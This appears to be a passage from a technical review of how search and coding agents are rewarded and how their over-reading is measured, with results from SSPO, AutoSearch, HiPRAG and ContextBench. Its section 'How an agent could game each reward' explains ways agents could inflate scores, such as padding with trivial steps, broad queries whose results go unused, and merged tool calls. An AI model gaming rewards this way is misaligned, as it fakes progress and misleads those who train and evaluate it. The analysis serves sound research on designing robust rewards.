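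If the copy finds a step more likely than the agent did, the step was probably sensible and gets less blame. The penalty on each step is multiplied by

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{agent}}}{P_{\text{copy}}},\; 1.2\right)$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the whole step, including its reasoning and its tool call. Successful attempts keep their ordinary advantages. Wu, Kuang and colleagues call the method SSPO.

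In practice the weight tends to be either close to zero or at its maximum, because a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token compound. Suppose a step has 200 tokens and the informed copy gives each of them a probability 2% higher than the agent did. The ratio is then about 1/52, which removes 98% of the penalty. If the copy gives each token a probability 2% lower, the weight reaches its maximum and the penalty rises by 20%.

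The informed copy is a poor example for an agent without the anchors to imitate, because the model needed only 3.5 turns per question with them in its prompt, instead of 17.7. Wu, Kuang and colleagues tested imitation as an alternative, along with two other versions. They trained Qwen3-8B for 50 steps on each, then scored the results on a subset of BrowseComp.

| Training | Uses anchors | Accuracy | Average turns |
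| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | No | 12.8% | 36.1 |
| Imitating the informed copy | Yes | 11.8% | 30.9 |
| Separate weight for each token | Yes | 11.8% | 35.5 |
| One weight per step (SSPO) | Yes | 14.5% | 37.5 |

The agent that imitated the copy searched less and answered fewer questions correctly. It may have learned to stop early without the information that made stopping early safe. The versions with weights for tokens and weights for steps differ by 2.7 points. This comparison is the cleanest test of the step signal here because both versions use the same anchors on the same failed attempts.

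The anchors also matter. Accuracy was 12.4% when the copy was given only the agent's wrong answer and 14.0% when it was given only the anchors. The wrong answer mainly increased the penalty on the final step, so it gave little guidance about which searches had been useful.

SSPO didn't reduce the number of turns. The informed copy favoured narrower searches, with fewer queries per step on average. In one example, it favoured a single query about one named employee over a step with four overlapping queries about the same company and conference. An agent that learns this preference may need more steps to ask about the same number of things.

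### Charging for searches

OTC, short for "Optimal Tool Calls via Reinforcement Learning" (2025), compares the number of tool calls in an attempt with an estimate of the fewest needed. Using fewer calls increases the reward only if the answer is correct.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that penalties on length or the number of searches can teach an agent to avoid searching even when it needs to. Group-relative training makes this a serious risk even when the penalty is tiny. Suppose all eight attempts at a question succeed, four with two searches and four with three, and each search lowers the reward by 0.01. The rewards are 0.98 and 0.97. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for four successes and four failures. A penalty ten times as large gives the same advantages, so reducing the penalty doesn't weaken the pressure to search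 less on questions that the agent always answers correctly.

If the penalty for searching also applies to failed attempts, training encourages the agent to search less on questions it never answers correctly, even though it may need to search more on them. OTC and HiPRAG prevent this by rewarding efficiency only when the answer is correct.

But a search penalty can still outweigh the benefit of searching when the agent uses the results poorly, as in the earlier example of a penalized read. Suppose the agent answers correctly 50% of the time by guessing and 55% of the time after one search. If that search lowers the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.9, the average reward is 0.495 with the search and 0.5 without it, so training favours guessing.

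In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to penalize only searches that come too late to be useful. They first made models search a fixed number of times. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple questions, a 14-billion-parameter model did about as well with one search as with more. On Bamboogle, whose questions combine several facts, it improved up to the third search and then got worse. A 7-billion-parameter model did best on Bamboogle with two searches, so the best number depends on the model as well as the question.

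During training, AutoSearch has the agent answer the question after every search. The minimal sufficient search depth is the number of searches the agent has made when its answer is first correct. The agent receives about 0.35 if that depth is one search, and 0.15 for each search if it is two. Each search beyond that depth reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent never answers correctly, it receives 0.025 for each search. It also receives separate rewards for the format, the final answer and any improvement in the intermediate answers.

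Removing the efficiency reward from the 3-billion-parameter agent had a large effect on how much it searched.

| Question set | Searches with the efficiency reward | Searches without it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 1.03 | 3.24 | 43.7% | 44.2% |
| HotpotQA | 1.49 | 3.21 | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Bamboogle | 1.83 | 3.30 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
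| Average of all six sets | 1.36 | 3.28 | 44.3% | 43.3% |

Without the efficiency reward, the agent made about three searches for simple and complicated questions alike, which looks like the fixed habit described earlier. With the reward, it made one search for simple questions and nearly two for the hardest set, and its average accuracy was slightly higher. Most of the extra searches were therefore unnecessary for accuracy.

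The agent trained without the efficiency reward still earned credit for improving its intermediate answers, which encourages searching, so its three searches aren't evidence of what outcome rewards alone would produce. Search-R1, trained from the same 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards, made only 1.52 searches per question. But Sun and colleagues found that Search-R1 searched little early in training and substantially more later, which is further evidence that outcome rewards can increase searching.

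Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the maximum number of searches low, so their experiment addresses the objection to penalties only for questions that a few searches can answer. On a BrowseComp question, a search that confirms a plausible guess may be essential, but AutoSearch would penalize it whenever the guess was right.

### Rewards for finding code

Coding agents sometimes leave localization to a separate search agent, which looks through the repository and returns a list of relevant places. The trainer can then compare that list with a reference list. Precision is the share of returned places that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the agent returned. A common way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ is

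$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a $\beta$ below 1 gives more weight to precision. *CodeScout* uses $\beta = 1$, the ordinary F1 score, which weighs the two equally. SWE-grep, a search agent that the company Cognition released in 2025, uses $\beta = 0.5$. Cognition's reasoning is that irrelevant code in the main agent's context does more harm than a missing piece, which the main agent can usually find with a few more searches.

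Suppose the reference list has four files. One agent returns two of them and nothing else, while another returns all four along with four irrelevant files. Both have an F1 score of 0.67. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first agent scores 0.83 and the second 0.56. SWE-grep's reward therefore favours returning too few files over too many.

Neither score depends on how much the search agent read while compiling its list, so an agent could open fifty files and return two without lowering its score. These rewards encourage the agent to return less unnecessary information, but limits on turns or tool calls are needed to keep the search itself short. If the reference list contains only the code that the human fix changed, a file that the agent had to read but not edit counts as an error.

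### Which gains hold up

The most reliable comparisons train the same model on the same questions and test it under the same limits.

| Method | Model | Accuracy, outcome only → with the method | Change in searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiPRAG | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.2% → 67.2% | Over-search 5.2% → 2.3% |
| AutoSearch | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8% → 48.0% | 2.36 → 1.27 searches |
| SSPO | Qwen3-8B | 43.6% → 46.0% | 20.0 → 20.5 turns |
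| SAPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B, BrowseComp at 64,000 tokens | 34.2% → 37.3% | No matching count |

The largest effect in the table is AutoSearch's reduction in searches. It made 46% fewer than Search-R1 with no loss of accuracy. Its gain in accuracy is less certain, since it was 11.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and only 1.2 points for the larger one. Sun and colleagues also trained the Search-R1 agents used in the comparison themselves.

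They did the same for StepSearch, which answered more questions correctly than Search-R1 with the smaller base model (35.3% compared with 32.9%) but fewer with the larger one (41.9% compared with 46.8%). With the smaller model, StepSearch also made twice as many searches as Search-R1, so penalizing redundancy doesn't guarantee fewer searches.

HiPRAG's gain in accuracy disappeared when Sun and colleagues tested it. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned HiPRAG agent answered 35.9% of questions correctly, compared with 41.7% for Search-R1. But Sun and colleagues required the whole answer to match the reference, while HiPRAG's training accepts any answer that contains it. An agent trained under HiPRAG's rule can learn to write long answers that fail the stricter test, so this result is weak evidence that the original gain was wrong. HiPRAG still reduced searching, from 2.24 to 1.39 searches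 per question.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues also trained the outcome-only agent for twice as many steps as the SSPO agent, and SSPO still matched or exceeded it. SSPO's extra calculation adds only about 5% to each training step. However, that figure excludes the work of finding the anchors, which also gave SSPO information that the outcome-only agent didn't have.

SAPO's most striking result comes from a test with a larger context than the agents had in training. With 128,000 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter SAPO agent answered 42.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, while the outcome-only agent answered 14.9%. At 64,000 tokens, the training limit, the gap was only 3.1 points. It widened mostly because the outcome-only agent's score fell from 34.2% at the shorter limit. That agent's attempts averaged about 38,000 tokens even at the longer limit, so the extra room should have made no difference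 to many of them. We don't know why its score fell, so we can't attribute the whole gap to better step credit.

### How an agent could game each reward

An agent can earn a higher step reward without searching better. HiPRAG's bonus depends on the share of good steps, so the agent can raise it by adding obvious ones. In the river example, five more true but trivial statements from memory would make eight of ten steps good and raise the reward from 1.24 to 1.32, as much as dropping the needless search would. The agent could also improve its chance of being marked correct by listing several candidates, because an answer only has to contain the reference.

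StepSearch rewards an agent for what its searches return, so the agent could write broad queries that retrieve the right documents and then ignore them. GDCR has the same weakness, and its reward for mentioning entities could teach the agent to repeat every name it has retrieved. Liu and colleagues found that the SAPO agent mentioned more of the entities it retrieved, but because it was rewarded for doing so, this isn't independent evidence that it used them. Standardizing the scores within each attempt limits the problem, because collecting more names can't raise the credit for every step at once.

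SSPO is harder to exploit because it changes only the size of an update and mostly affects failed attempts. It could still favour steps that only make sense to a model that has seen the evidence, such as searching for the right person before any search result points to them. In AutoSearch, an agent that can't answer a question could earn a reward of 0.025 for each additional new search, although the low maximum limits the total.

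If one search call can contain several queries, an agent penalized for each call can easily reduce the penalty by combining queries. The agents in *LiteResearcher* already sent several queries at once, so a penalty per call could lower the number of calls without reducing the amount of searching. Similarly, an agent rewarded for precision in code retrieval could leave out every file it is unsure of.

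One way to check for gaming is to measure the behaviour with a test that wasn't used in training. Sun and colleagues did this for HiPRAG by counting the questions that an agent could already have answered correctly before its last search. This test measures searches made after the agent has gathered enough information, while HiPRAG's own detector measures searches for what the agent already knows. With the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the share of such questions on Bamboogle was 29.8% for Search-R1 and 11.3% for HiPRAG. The share was also lower for HiPRAG on four of the other five question sets. An agent that gives fewer correct answers will automatically have a lower share, but the two agents' accuracy on Bamboogle was similar, at 37.1% and 34.7%. HiPRAG therefore seems to have removed some unnecessary searches, including a kind that its detector isn't designed to measure.

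## Comparing what agents read with what the task needed

ContextBench, a benchmark released in February 2026, makes it possible to compare what agents read with what the task required. It provides the required code, called the "gold context", for each of 1,136 coding tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The comparison can show whether an agent needed the files it opened, which a count of those files can't.

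### How annotators built the gold contexts

ContextBench started with about 4,400 tasks from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and removed duplicates, tasks that most models solved easily, and tasks that needed very little code. The remaining tasks probably require more reading than fixing a typical bug, so an agent that reads the same amount for every task would look more wasteful on the removed tasks.

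Expert developers then annotated each task, starting from the reference patch, which is the fix a human wrote. They traced the code that the patch depends on and selected only what seemed strictly necessary to resolve the issue. Each task took about 40 minutes on average, and the annotators couldn't see each other's selections.

To check that a selection was sufficient, the researchers gave it to a strong model, such as GPT-5, that had no access to the rest of the repository. They counted the selection as sufficient if at least one of the model's five attempted fixes passed all the tests. They also removed clearly redundant code, as long as the selection remained sufficient. They don't claim that the resulting gold context is the smallest possible, because there are too many combinations of code to check. On average, it has about 460 lines in four files.

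One success in five attempts is a weak test, and a model that has memorized the original fix could pass even if the gold context is incomplete. OpenAI's audit found signs of such memorization in all the leading models it tested. Running the same model without the gold context would show how much the context contributes. *VulContextBench* (2026), a later benchmark of 111 security flaws, includes this control. GPT-5.5 had to identify each flaw from the code change that introduced it. It succeeded in 27.0% of samples with the change alone and in 75.1% with the gold context added. The gold contexts therefore contain useful information overall, although this doesn't show that each one is complete.

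### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a task has 200 lines of gold context. An agent retrieves 400 lines, and 120 of them are gold. Its context recall is 120/200 = 0.60 and its precision is 120/400 = 0.30. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 + 0.60} = 0.40$$

GPT-5's average scores on ContextBench are almost the same as in this example, with a recall of 0.606 and a precision of 0.301. Yet its reported F1 is 0.312, because the researchers calculated F1 for each task and then averaged the results. (ContextBench's *Metrics* page calls this the macro average.)

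An agent might have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1 on one task, and a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 0.5 on another. Its average recall and precision are again 0.60 and 0.30, but its F1 scores are only 0.18 and 0.29, with a mean of 0.23. F1 is low whenever either recall or precision is low, so an agent that reads far too much on one task and too little on another gets a low mean F1. For all four models the researchers tested, the reported F1 is 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the F1 calculated from average recall and precision. Their balance of recall and precision must therefore vary considerably between tasks.

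### What four models retrieved

The researchers ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, the harness that offers only a shell, on a smaller selection of the tasks. These are the scores for individual lines of code.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Mean F1 | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.344 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.311 | 36.4% |
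| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.332 | 40.2% |

By this measure, about 70% of the lines GPT-5 retrieved and about 63% of the lines Claude retrieved were unnecessary. This is direct evidence of gathering beyond the annotated need, but it comes from finished models, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the excess. Despite this excess, both models missed about 40% of the gold lines.

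The researchers conclude that language models consistently favour recall over precision. Their table supports this only for GPT-5 and Claude. Gemini and Devstral had higher precision than recall, and Gemini missed more than two-thirds of the gold lines.

The excess also looks smaller when measured in whole files. Across the models, 67% to 75% of retrieved files were gold. For GPT-5, 71% of retrieved files were gold, compared with 30% of retrieved lines, so much of its excess was probably extra lines in gold files. Retrieving those extra lines can be sensible, because finding the exact lines may take another turn, while reading a longer passage takes only some extra context.

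The models also divided their reading differently.

| Model | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | Redundancy | Usage drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119.29 | 0.487 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 29.74 | 0.708 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26.29 | 0.558 | 0.431 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 11.98 | 0.672 | 0.435 |

GPT-5 viewed more lines per task than Devstral, although Devstral took almost four times as many steps. Multiplying the averages gives about 700 lines per task for GPT-5 and about 265 for Devstral, including repeats, so ranking the two by retrieval steps would wrongly put Devstral first.

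### Declared context and inspected code

Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the files and line ranges it had used to write it, leaving out test code. This list is its declared context. The trajectory separately records everything the agent inspected. In the researchers' definitions, recall, precision and F1 apply to the declared context, while redundancy applies to the inspected code. Usage drop compares the two:

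$$\text{usage drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{gold lines declared}}{\text{gold lines inspected}}$$

Suppose the agent in the earlier example inspected 1,000 lines, including 150 gold ones, before declaring its 400 lines. Its usage drop is 1 − 120/150 = 0.20. Scoring everything it inspected raises recall from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowers precision from 0.30 to 0.15. The first results table leaves out the 600 lines that the agent inspected but didn't declare, so it can leave out much of the unnecessary reading.

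ContextBench's documentation is inconsistent about which set the scores use. According to the *Agent Trajectory Extractors* page, the software takes mini-SWE-agent's final context from the declared list, but the *Evaluation Pipeline* page describes scoring all the code the agent viewed.

The published numbers fit the declared list better. If the final context included everything inspected, the usage drop would be zero. The researchers also report an efficiency score, the average over all steps of the recall the agent has reached so far. Recall so far can't fall as the agent reads more, so its average can't exceed its final value. Gemini's efficiency is 0.529, but its recall in the first table is 0.313. If both scores count lines, they must therefore cover different sets of code.

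The term "usage drop" is misleading because the score depends on what the agent reports, not what it used. An agent could rely on a function and forget to list it. Dividing each model's recall by the share of gold lines it kept gives a rough estimate of how much gold context it inspected. The estimate is about 0.74 for GPT-5, 0.73 for Claude, 0.72 for Devstral and 0.55 for Gemini. Devstral may have found nearly as much of the gold context as the two strongest models, even though it reported much less.

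Devstral's figures are less reliable than the others. In one reply it wrote 107 commands, along with comments on results it had never received. The harness, which accepts only one command at a time, rejected the reply. If the scoring software counted the files named in those commands as read, the figures for Devstral's retrieval steps and usage drop are too high.

The researchers also ran GPT-5 in four more elaborate harnesses, which often scored worse overall than mini-SWE-agent. Prometheus, a harness that searches a graph of the code, had higher recall but lower precision. Some of these differences could come from how reads are recorded, because the software that extracts them differs between harnesses. For SWE-agent, it includes only steps with explicit line ranges.

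Other studies use different definitions of what an agent has reached. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) doesn't count a file as reached if the agent only saw its path in results from a code search engine. The definition can greatly change the count. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), agents mentioned an average of 50.5 different files per attempt but visited only 6.5. For research agents, *Harness-1* (2026) reports recall separately for all the documents an agent encountered and for those it selected at the end.

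### What redundancy measures

The researchers calculate redundancy by finding the share of lines in each retrieval step after the first that the agent had already seen, then averaging these shares. Claude's score of 0.708 means that, on average, about 71% of the lines in a step were repeats. Because a step of 10 lines counts as much as one of 500, the share of repeats among all the lines it read could be higher or lower.

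Suppose an agent reads 200 new lines, rereads 20 of them, and then reads 180 new ones. The two later steps have redundancies of 1 and 0, so the average is 0.50. The formula on the *Metrics* page instead divides the repeated lines by all the lines read, which gives 20/400 = 0.05. An agent that often goes back to check a few lines would look much more wasteful under the first formula than under the second.

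Some rereading is also useful. In *CORVUS* (2026), 834 of the 3,207 file reads by agents using Claude Sonnet 4, or 26%, were repeat reads of the same file. According to the paper, an agent may reread a file because the file has changed, because it is checking that an edit worked, or because the earlier text is so far back in a long context that the model no longer uses it well. Only the last case is a strict duplicate read, which fetches unchanged information that is already in the context, and even then the reread can help.

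### Need in hindsight

Annotators know the fix when they decide what was necessary, but the agent has to find it. In the earlier example of a bug in either the parser or the printer, the agent may open the printer to rule it out, which can be worthwhile. But if the bug turns out to be in the parser, the printer may not be in the gold context, and the read then counts as excess.

The sufficiency test doesn't solve this problem. Because the model is given the right code, the test shows that the code is enough to write a fix, but not that it is enough to find where the fix belongs. Even an ideal agent would therefore have a precision below 1 on many tasks. We don't know how far below, since the annotations don't mark the files a careful developer would have opened to rule out other causes.

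One of the researchers' case studies shows why such reads matter. A bug in Django, a Python web framework, made it ignore time zone settings for several kinds of database. An agent in the OpenHands harness searched for a function that exists only in the MySQL code, and fixed the bug there. It never opened the corresponding SQLite and Oracle code, although it had seen both directories in a file listing and had reproduced the bug in SQLite. The agent needed to read that code, but if the bug had affected only MySQL, opening it would have been just as reasonable and would have lowered the agent's precision.

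The gold context comes from one known patch, and another correct patch might depend on different code. The researchers tested this on 82 tasks for which they had alternative patches that passed the tests. They built a gold context for each patch and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which divides the amount of code that two contexts share by the total amount that appears in either. The mean was 0.95, which is about the similarity of two 200-line contexts that share 195 lines.

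This is good evidence that the exact wording of a patch makes little difference. But the alternatives were semantically equivalent, meaning they made the same change with different code. An agent could instead fix the problem in another part of the program, which could require reading other files. The researchers also used the same tracing procedure for every patch, so they would have missed the same exploratory reads each time. The 82 tasks are only 7% of the benchmark.

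### Broader definitions of need

*CodeGrep* (2026) counts a file as needed if the patch changes it, or if earlier agents opened it while working on the issue and then reasoned about it at some length. This captures reading that didn't lead to an edit, but it can also count irrelevant files as needed, because an agent may open one and write a long explanation of why it is irrelevant.

Under another broad definition, agents seem to read very few unnecessary files. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) uses an automatic rule to identify useful files. When people judged a sample, 94.4% of the files the rule selected were helpful, and the rule found 97.6% of the helpful files. By this rule, 93.8% of the files that Qwen3Coder-30B read with only a shell were relevant, compared with 67% to 75% for the models in ContextBench. The broader definition may explain part of the gap, though the models and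 tasks also differ. The same agent's recall was only 40.6%, so its main problem was failing to read useful files. A tool for searching in ordinary language raised its recall to 45.2% but lowered its precision from 93.8% to 89.1%.

What an agent needs to read also depends on what counts as success. An agent can pass the tests by writing a new function that duplicates an existing one. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) examined whether agents reused functions already in the repository. Combinations of model and harness that viewed at least 900 lines of source code in each round of work reused 47% to 61% of the relevant functions, while those that viewed fewer than 700 reused 35% to 42%. The stronger combinations may do more of both, so this doesn't prove that reading caused the reuse. But it suggests that code may be worth reading even if an agent could pass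 the tests without it.

A recall score based on reading can be nearly perfect even when agents don't reuse some of the code they read. When the relevant functions were ones the agent had written in earlier rounds, every combination read at least 98.9% of them but reused only 67.0% to 86.4%.

### Later benchmarks

ContextBench's results are for older models, and its leaderboard still listed only the original four in March 2026. Several later benchmarks also compare what agents read with reference lists, mostly of files rather than lines.

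In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), the recorded agents touched no gold files in 27% to 35% of samples, depending on the agent and the test. A ranking produced without interaction placed at least one gold file in its top 20 in 68.6% of samples, slightly more often than the weakest agent reached one. The ranking and the agents missed different samples, so neither could simply replace the other.

By contrast, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* reports that agents found all the required files in 93.5% of its Django tasks and 100% of its scikit-learn tasks. These repositories are well known, so the agents may have remembered where to look. The two studies' results differ widely, so how much agents miss on one set of tasks may not generalize to others.

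The right score also depends on what the agent receiving the files can do with them. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, tested five models as separate explorers that pass a list of files to another agent. If that agent can check the files and drop the wrong ones, the explorer should aim for good coverage. If it can work only with the listed files, F1 or an exact match is a better measure because extra files may do harm.

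### Scores during training

Measuring growth and excess together would require scoring successive versions of an agent against the same gold contexts, using both recall and precision. No published study appears to have done this for a coding agent. The closest is *CWM* (2025), which tracks the share of files changed in the human fix that the agent also edited. This share rose from 58% to over 66% in the first 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The increase suggests better localization, but the measure leaves out files that the agent only read. An agent could also raise its score by editing more files, since without a precision score, editing the wrong ones doesn't count against it.

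Records of recall are longer for search agents. *T-Search* (2026) trained agents with recall as the main reward, scored on the set of passages they submitted at the end. Over about 70 training steps, recall rose from 0.44 to 0.53 for the English agent and from 0.27 to 0.40 for the Russian one, while both made more search calls. The extra searches probably found more of the required evidence, but the agents were rewarded for finding it, so the result doesn't show whether rewarding final success would have the same effect. With rewards based on precision or F1, the agents made fewer searches early in training and stopped with incomplete evidence.

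*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares two earlier methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, with a new one that trains agents to judge whether they have enough evidence. Recall rose steadily under the new method. Under the earlier ones, agents made fewer distinct queries as training went on, while recall stayed about the same. The dropped queries may have returned little useful evidence, but without precision scores we can't tell whether the remaining searches were less wasteful.

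Without precision scores, we can't tell how much of the doubling in files explored that Du and colleagues recorded was useful. Suppose a task requires four files, called gold files, and the agent opens three files at the start of training, two of them gold. At the end of training it opens seven. If those seven include all four gold files, recall rises from 0.50 to 1.00 and precision falls only from 0.67 to 0.57. If they still include only two, all the added reading is excess, so recall stays at 0.50 and precision falls to 0.29.

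Existing data might be enough to tell these cases apart. Du and colleagues' validation rounds used SWE-bench Verified, and ContextBench drew some of its tasks from the same benchmark. If the trajectories from those rounds still exist, researchers could take the tasks that the two projects share and score everything the agent inspected before its first edit.

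## Experiments that remove or supply context

A gold context can show that an agent read code outside the annotators' list, but not what the agent would have done without that code. Researchers can test this by deleting part of a trajectory, or by giving the agent something it would otherwise have had to find, and comparing the result with an unchanged run. If the agent does just as well without a passage, that is better evidence that the passage was unnecessary than a label applied afterwards.

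Deleting text from the context can still understate how much the agent needed it. Suppose the agent in the two-file example reads the parser, finds the bug and fixes it. Deleting the parser's text after the edit may change nothing, even though the agent needed it to find the bug, because the deletion only tests whether the agent still needs the text. Testing whether the agent needed to read the parser requires withholding the text from the start. The agent may also fetch deleted text again, so its success rate can stay the same while its number of steps rises.

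The experiments below all use models whose training is complete. They provide evidence about whether agents gather more information than they need, but they can't show whether reinforcement learning made agents gather more.

### Four types of waste

After inspecting trajectories by hand, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, divided waste into four types.

| Type | What the agent does | Class |
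| --- | --- | --- |
| Restate | Repeats something already in the context, such as a tool result or its own plan | Strict waste |
| Duplicate fetch | Calls a tool again for unchanged information it already has | Strict waste |
| Padding | Writes text that doesn't advance the task, such as announcing an action just before taking it | Strict waste |
| Detour | Explores a reasonable route that proves unnecessary | Separate |

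A language model judge reads the whole trajectory and quotes every passage that the agent could have left out. It is instructed to count rereading an unchanged file as a duplicate, but not rerunning a test after an edit. The judge isn't given the outcome of the attempt, but it sees the later turns. Zeng and colleagues separate detours from strict waste because the judge identifies detours with the same hindsight as a human annotator.

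The study applied the judge to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on customer service, coding and general tool use. About 18% of output tokens were waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent's waste was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the task.

Detours were the largest type for almost all the models. The paper shows the share of duplicate fetches only in a chart, without percentages. Neither the detour share nor the duplicate-fetch share measures how much agents read, because the judge marks only what the model writes, so a needless read counts only as the short command that opened the file. A detour may involve no reading. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K3 repeatedly wrote out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix, and later abandoned it.

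The mix of waste also changed when Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi-K3's reasoning effort. The model generally made fewer detours but restated more in its reasoning.

The labels can also miss long stretches of useless activity. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents often kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. They wrote substantially more, but their measured share of waste fell because the judge classified many retries as reasonable.

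### Deleting the marked text

To check the labels, Zeng and colleagues deleted the strict waste from the first part of a trajectory and let the agent continue from there. They tested Kimi-K3, which exposes its full reasoning, on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with many unfamiliar tools.

| Benchmark | Point of deletion | Share of the model's text deleted | Solved, original → after deletion | Attempts that got worse / better |
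| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% of the way | 19.8% | 81.7% → 81.7% | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50% | 14.2% | 86.0% → 86.0% | 1 / 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 15.9% | 91.3% → 91.3% | 0 / 0 |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 1 | 47.5% | 75.3% → 65.6% | 9 / 0 |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 2 | 40.8% | 74.2% → 74.2% | 2 / 2 |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 3 | 32.0% | 71.8% → 73.2% | 0 / 1 |

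The SWE-bench results support the labels, although the deletions were small, with medians of 350 to 813 tokens. The first MCP-Atlas result does not support them, because all nine changes went in the same direction, which would happen only about once in 256 experiments if the deletion had made no difference. The judge had marked almost half of what the agent wrote in its first turn as strict waste, but some of it seems to have helped, perhaps because restating the request helped the model keep track of what the task required.

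Success is a coarse measure, so Zeng and colleagues also looked at the agent's next action. At each sampled turn, they deleted the marked passages from earlier reasoning and had the model write its next turn 16 times. They then used a statistical test to check whether these actions differed by more than chance from 16 generated with the unchanged context. As a control, they repeated the test with all earlier reasoning deleted.

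| Benchmark | Turns changed, marked waste deleted | Turns changed, all earlier reasoning deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | 10.5% | 37.9% |

At the threshold used, about 5% of turns would count as changed even if the deletion had no effect, so the 3.0% on SWE-bench is no more than expected by chance. There was a detectable shift across all SWE-bench turns, but it was only 1.8% of the ordinary variation between the model's own continuations. The 10.5% on MCP-Atlas is about twice the chance rate, so some of the marked text there probably influenced the agent.

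The control deletes far more text than the main test, which could explain part of the gap between their results. A fairer control would delete the same amount of reasoning as the main test, chosen at random.

In a third experiment, a judge marked restated text and padding in the agent's reasoning while the agent was working. Each time marked text was deleted, the model rewrote its response and tool call from the shortened reasoning. This removed 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified and 46% on MCP-Atlas. The share of tasks solved went from 89.0% to 89.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 65.0% to 62.3% on MCP-Atlas. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the share to 73.0% and 56.0%, respectively.

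The judge marks text that the model wrote, and the files the agent had read stayed in the context, so these experiments don't show that the reads were needless. Keeping the files may be why the deletions did so little harm, since an agent can more easily do without its summary of a file when the file is still there. The experiments also did not delete detours, the largest type of waste. Deleting those could do harm if the agent forgot that a route had failed and tried it again.

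### Deleting what the agent read

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) also removed tool output in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*. They found that the average SWE-bench Verified trajectory contained 48,400 tokens, 30,400 of them from tools. Nearly every trajectory they inspected began with a list of all the files in the repository, including cache files irrelevant to the bug.

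AgentDiet uses a second model to shorten each of an agent's long steps, two steps after the agent takes it. It uses a second model because, in an earlier design, the agent often ignored a tool for erasing its own old steps and carried on with the task, even when the prompt told it only to use the tool. An experiment on 100 tasks compared AgentDiet with cruder ways of deleting text from steps of more than 500 tokens.

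| Treatment of long, older steps | Text kept | Solved | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 100% | 65% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini removes what seems unnecessary | 28.6% | 65% | 38.9 |
| Delete 75% at random | 25.0% | 64% | 45.0 |
| Delete everything | 0% | 58% | 45.4 |

Random deletion was almost as harmless to the success rate as careful deletion, but it added about five steps to the agent's runs. Xiao, Gao and colleagues explain the extra steps as the agent recovering lost information through further tool calls. Careful deletion removed nearly as much text and added no steps, so most of what it removed was probably no longer useful.

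The agent solved seven fewer tasks after everything was deleted. Some of that drop may be chance, and some may come from the 50-step limit, because an agent that averages 45 steps will often run out before it can recover what was deleted.

The careful version also maintained performance in the main evaluation, on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 64.5% of them with its full history and 66.5% with AgentDiet, which cut its input tokens by 39.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solve rate went from 50.5% to 52.0% with 40.9% fewer input tokens.

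*TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule. Whenever the agent edits the code, the harness deletes all earlier tool output and keeps only the commands. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 84 of 100 tasks under this rule and 77 with its full history, a difference that may be due to chance. The average number of steps rose from 13.9 to 18.8, probably because the agent had to retrieve some of the deleted output again.

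By the time the agent edited the code, it evidently no longer needed much of what it had read earlier, as in the parser example. This is a good reason to discard old text, but it doesn't mean the agent could have skipped the reading.

### Supplying the location of the code

In the trajectories that Xiao, Liu and colleagues examined, localization took up 69.6% of GPT-5.6-Luna's tool calls, while editing took up 2.5%. To test whether the agent needed its search history, they gave it the code location found by an earlier localization, without the steps that led there. The agent then inspected the code, edited it and tested its fix as usual.

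| Condition | Solved | Input tokens per task | Output tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 77 of 100 | 251,224 | 6,545 |
| Location supplied | 78 of 100 | 174,844 | 5,651 |

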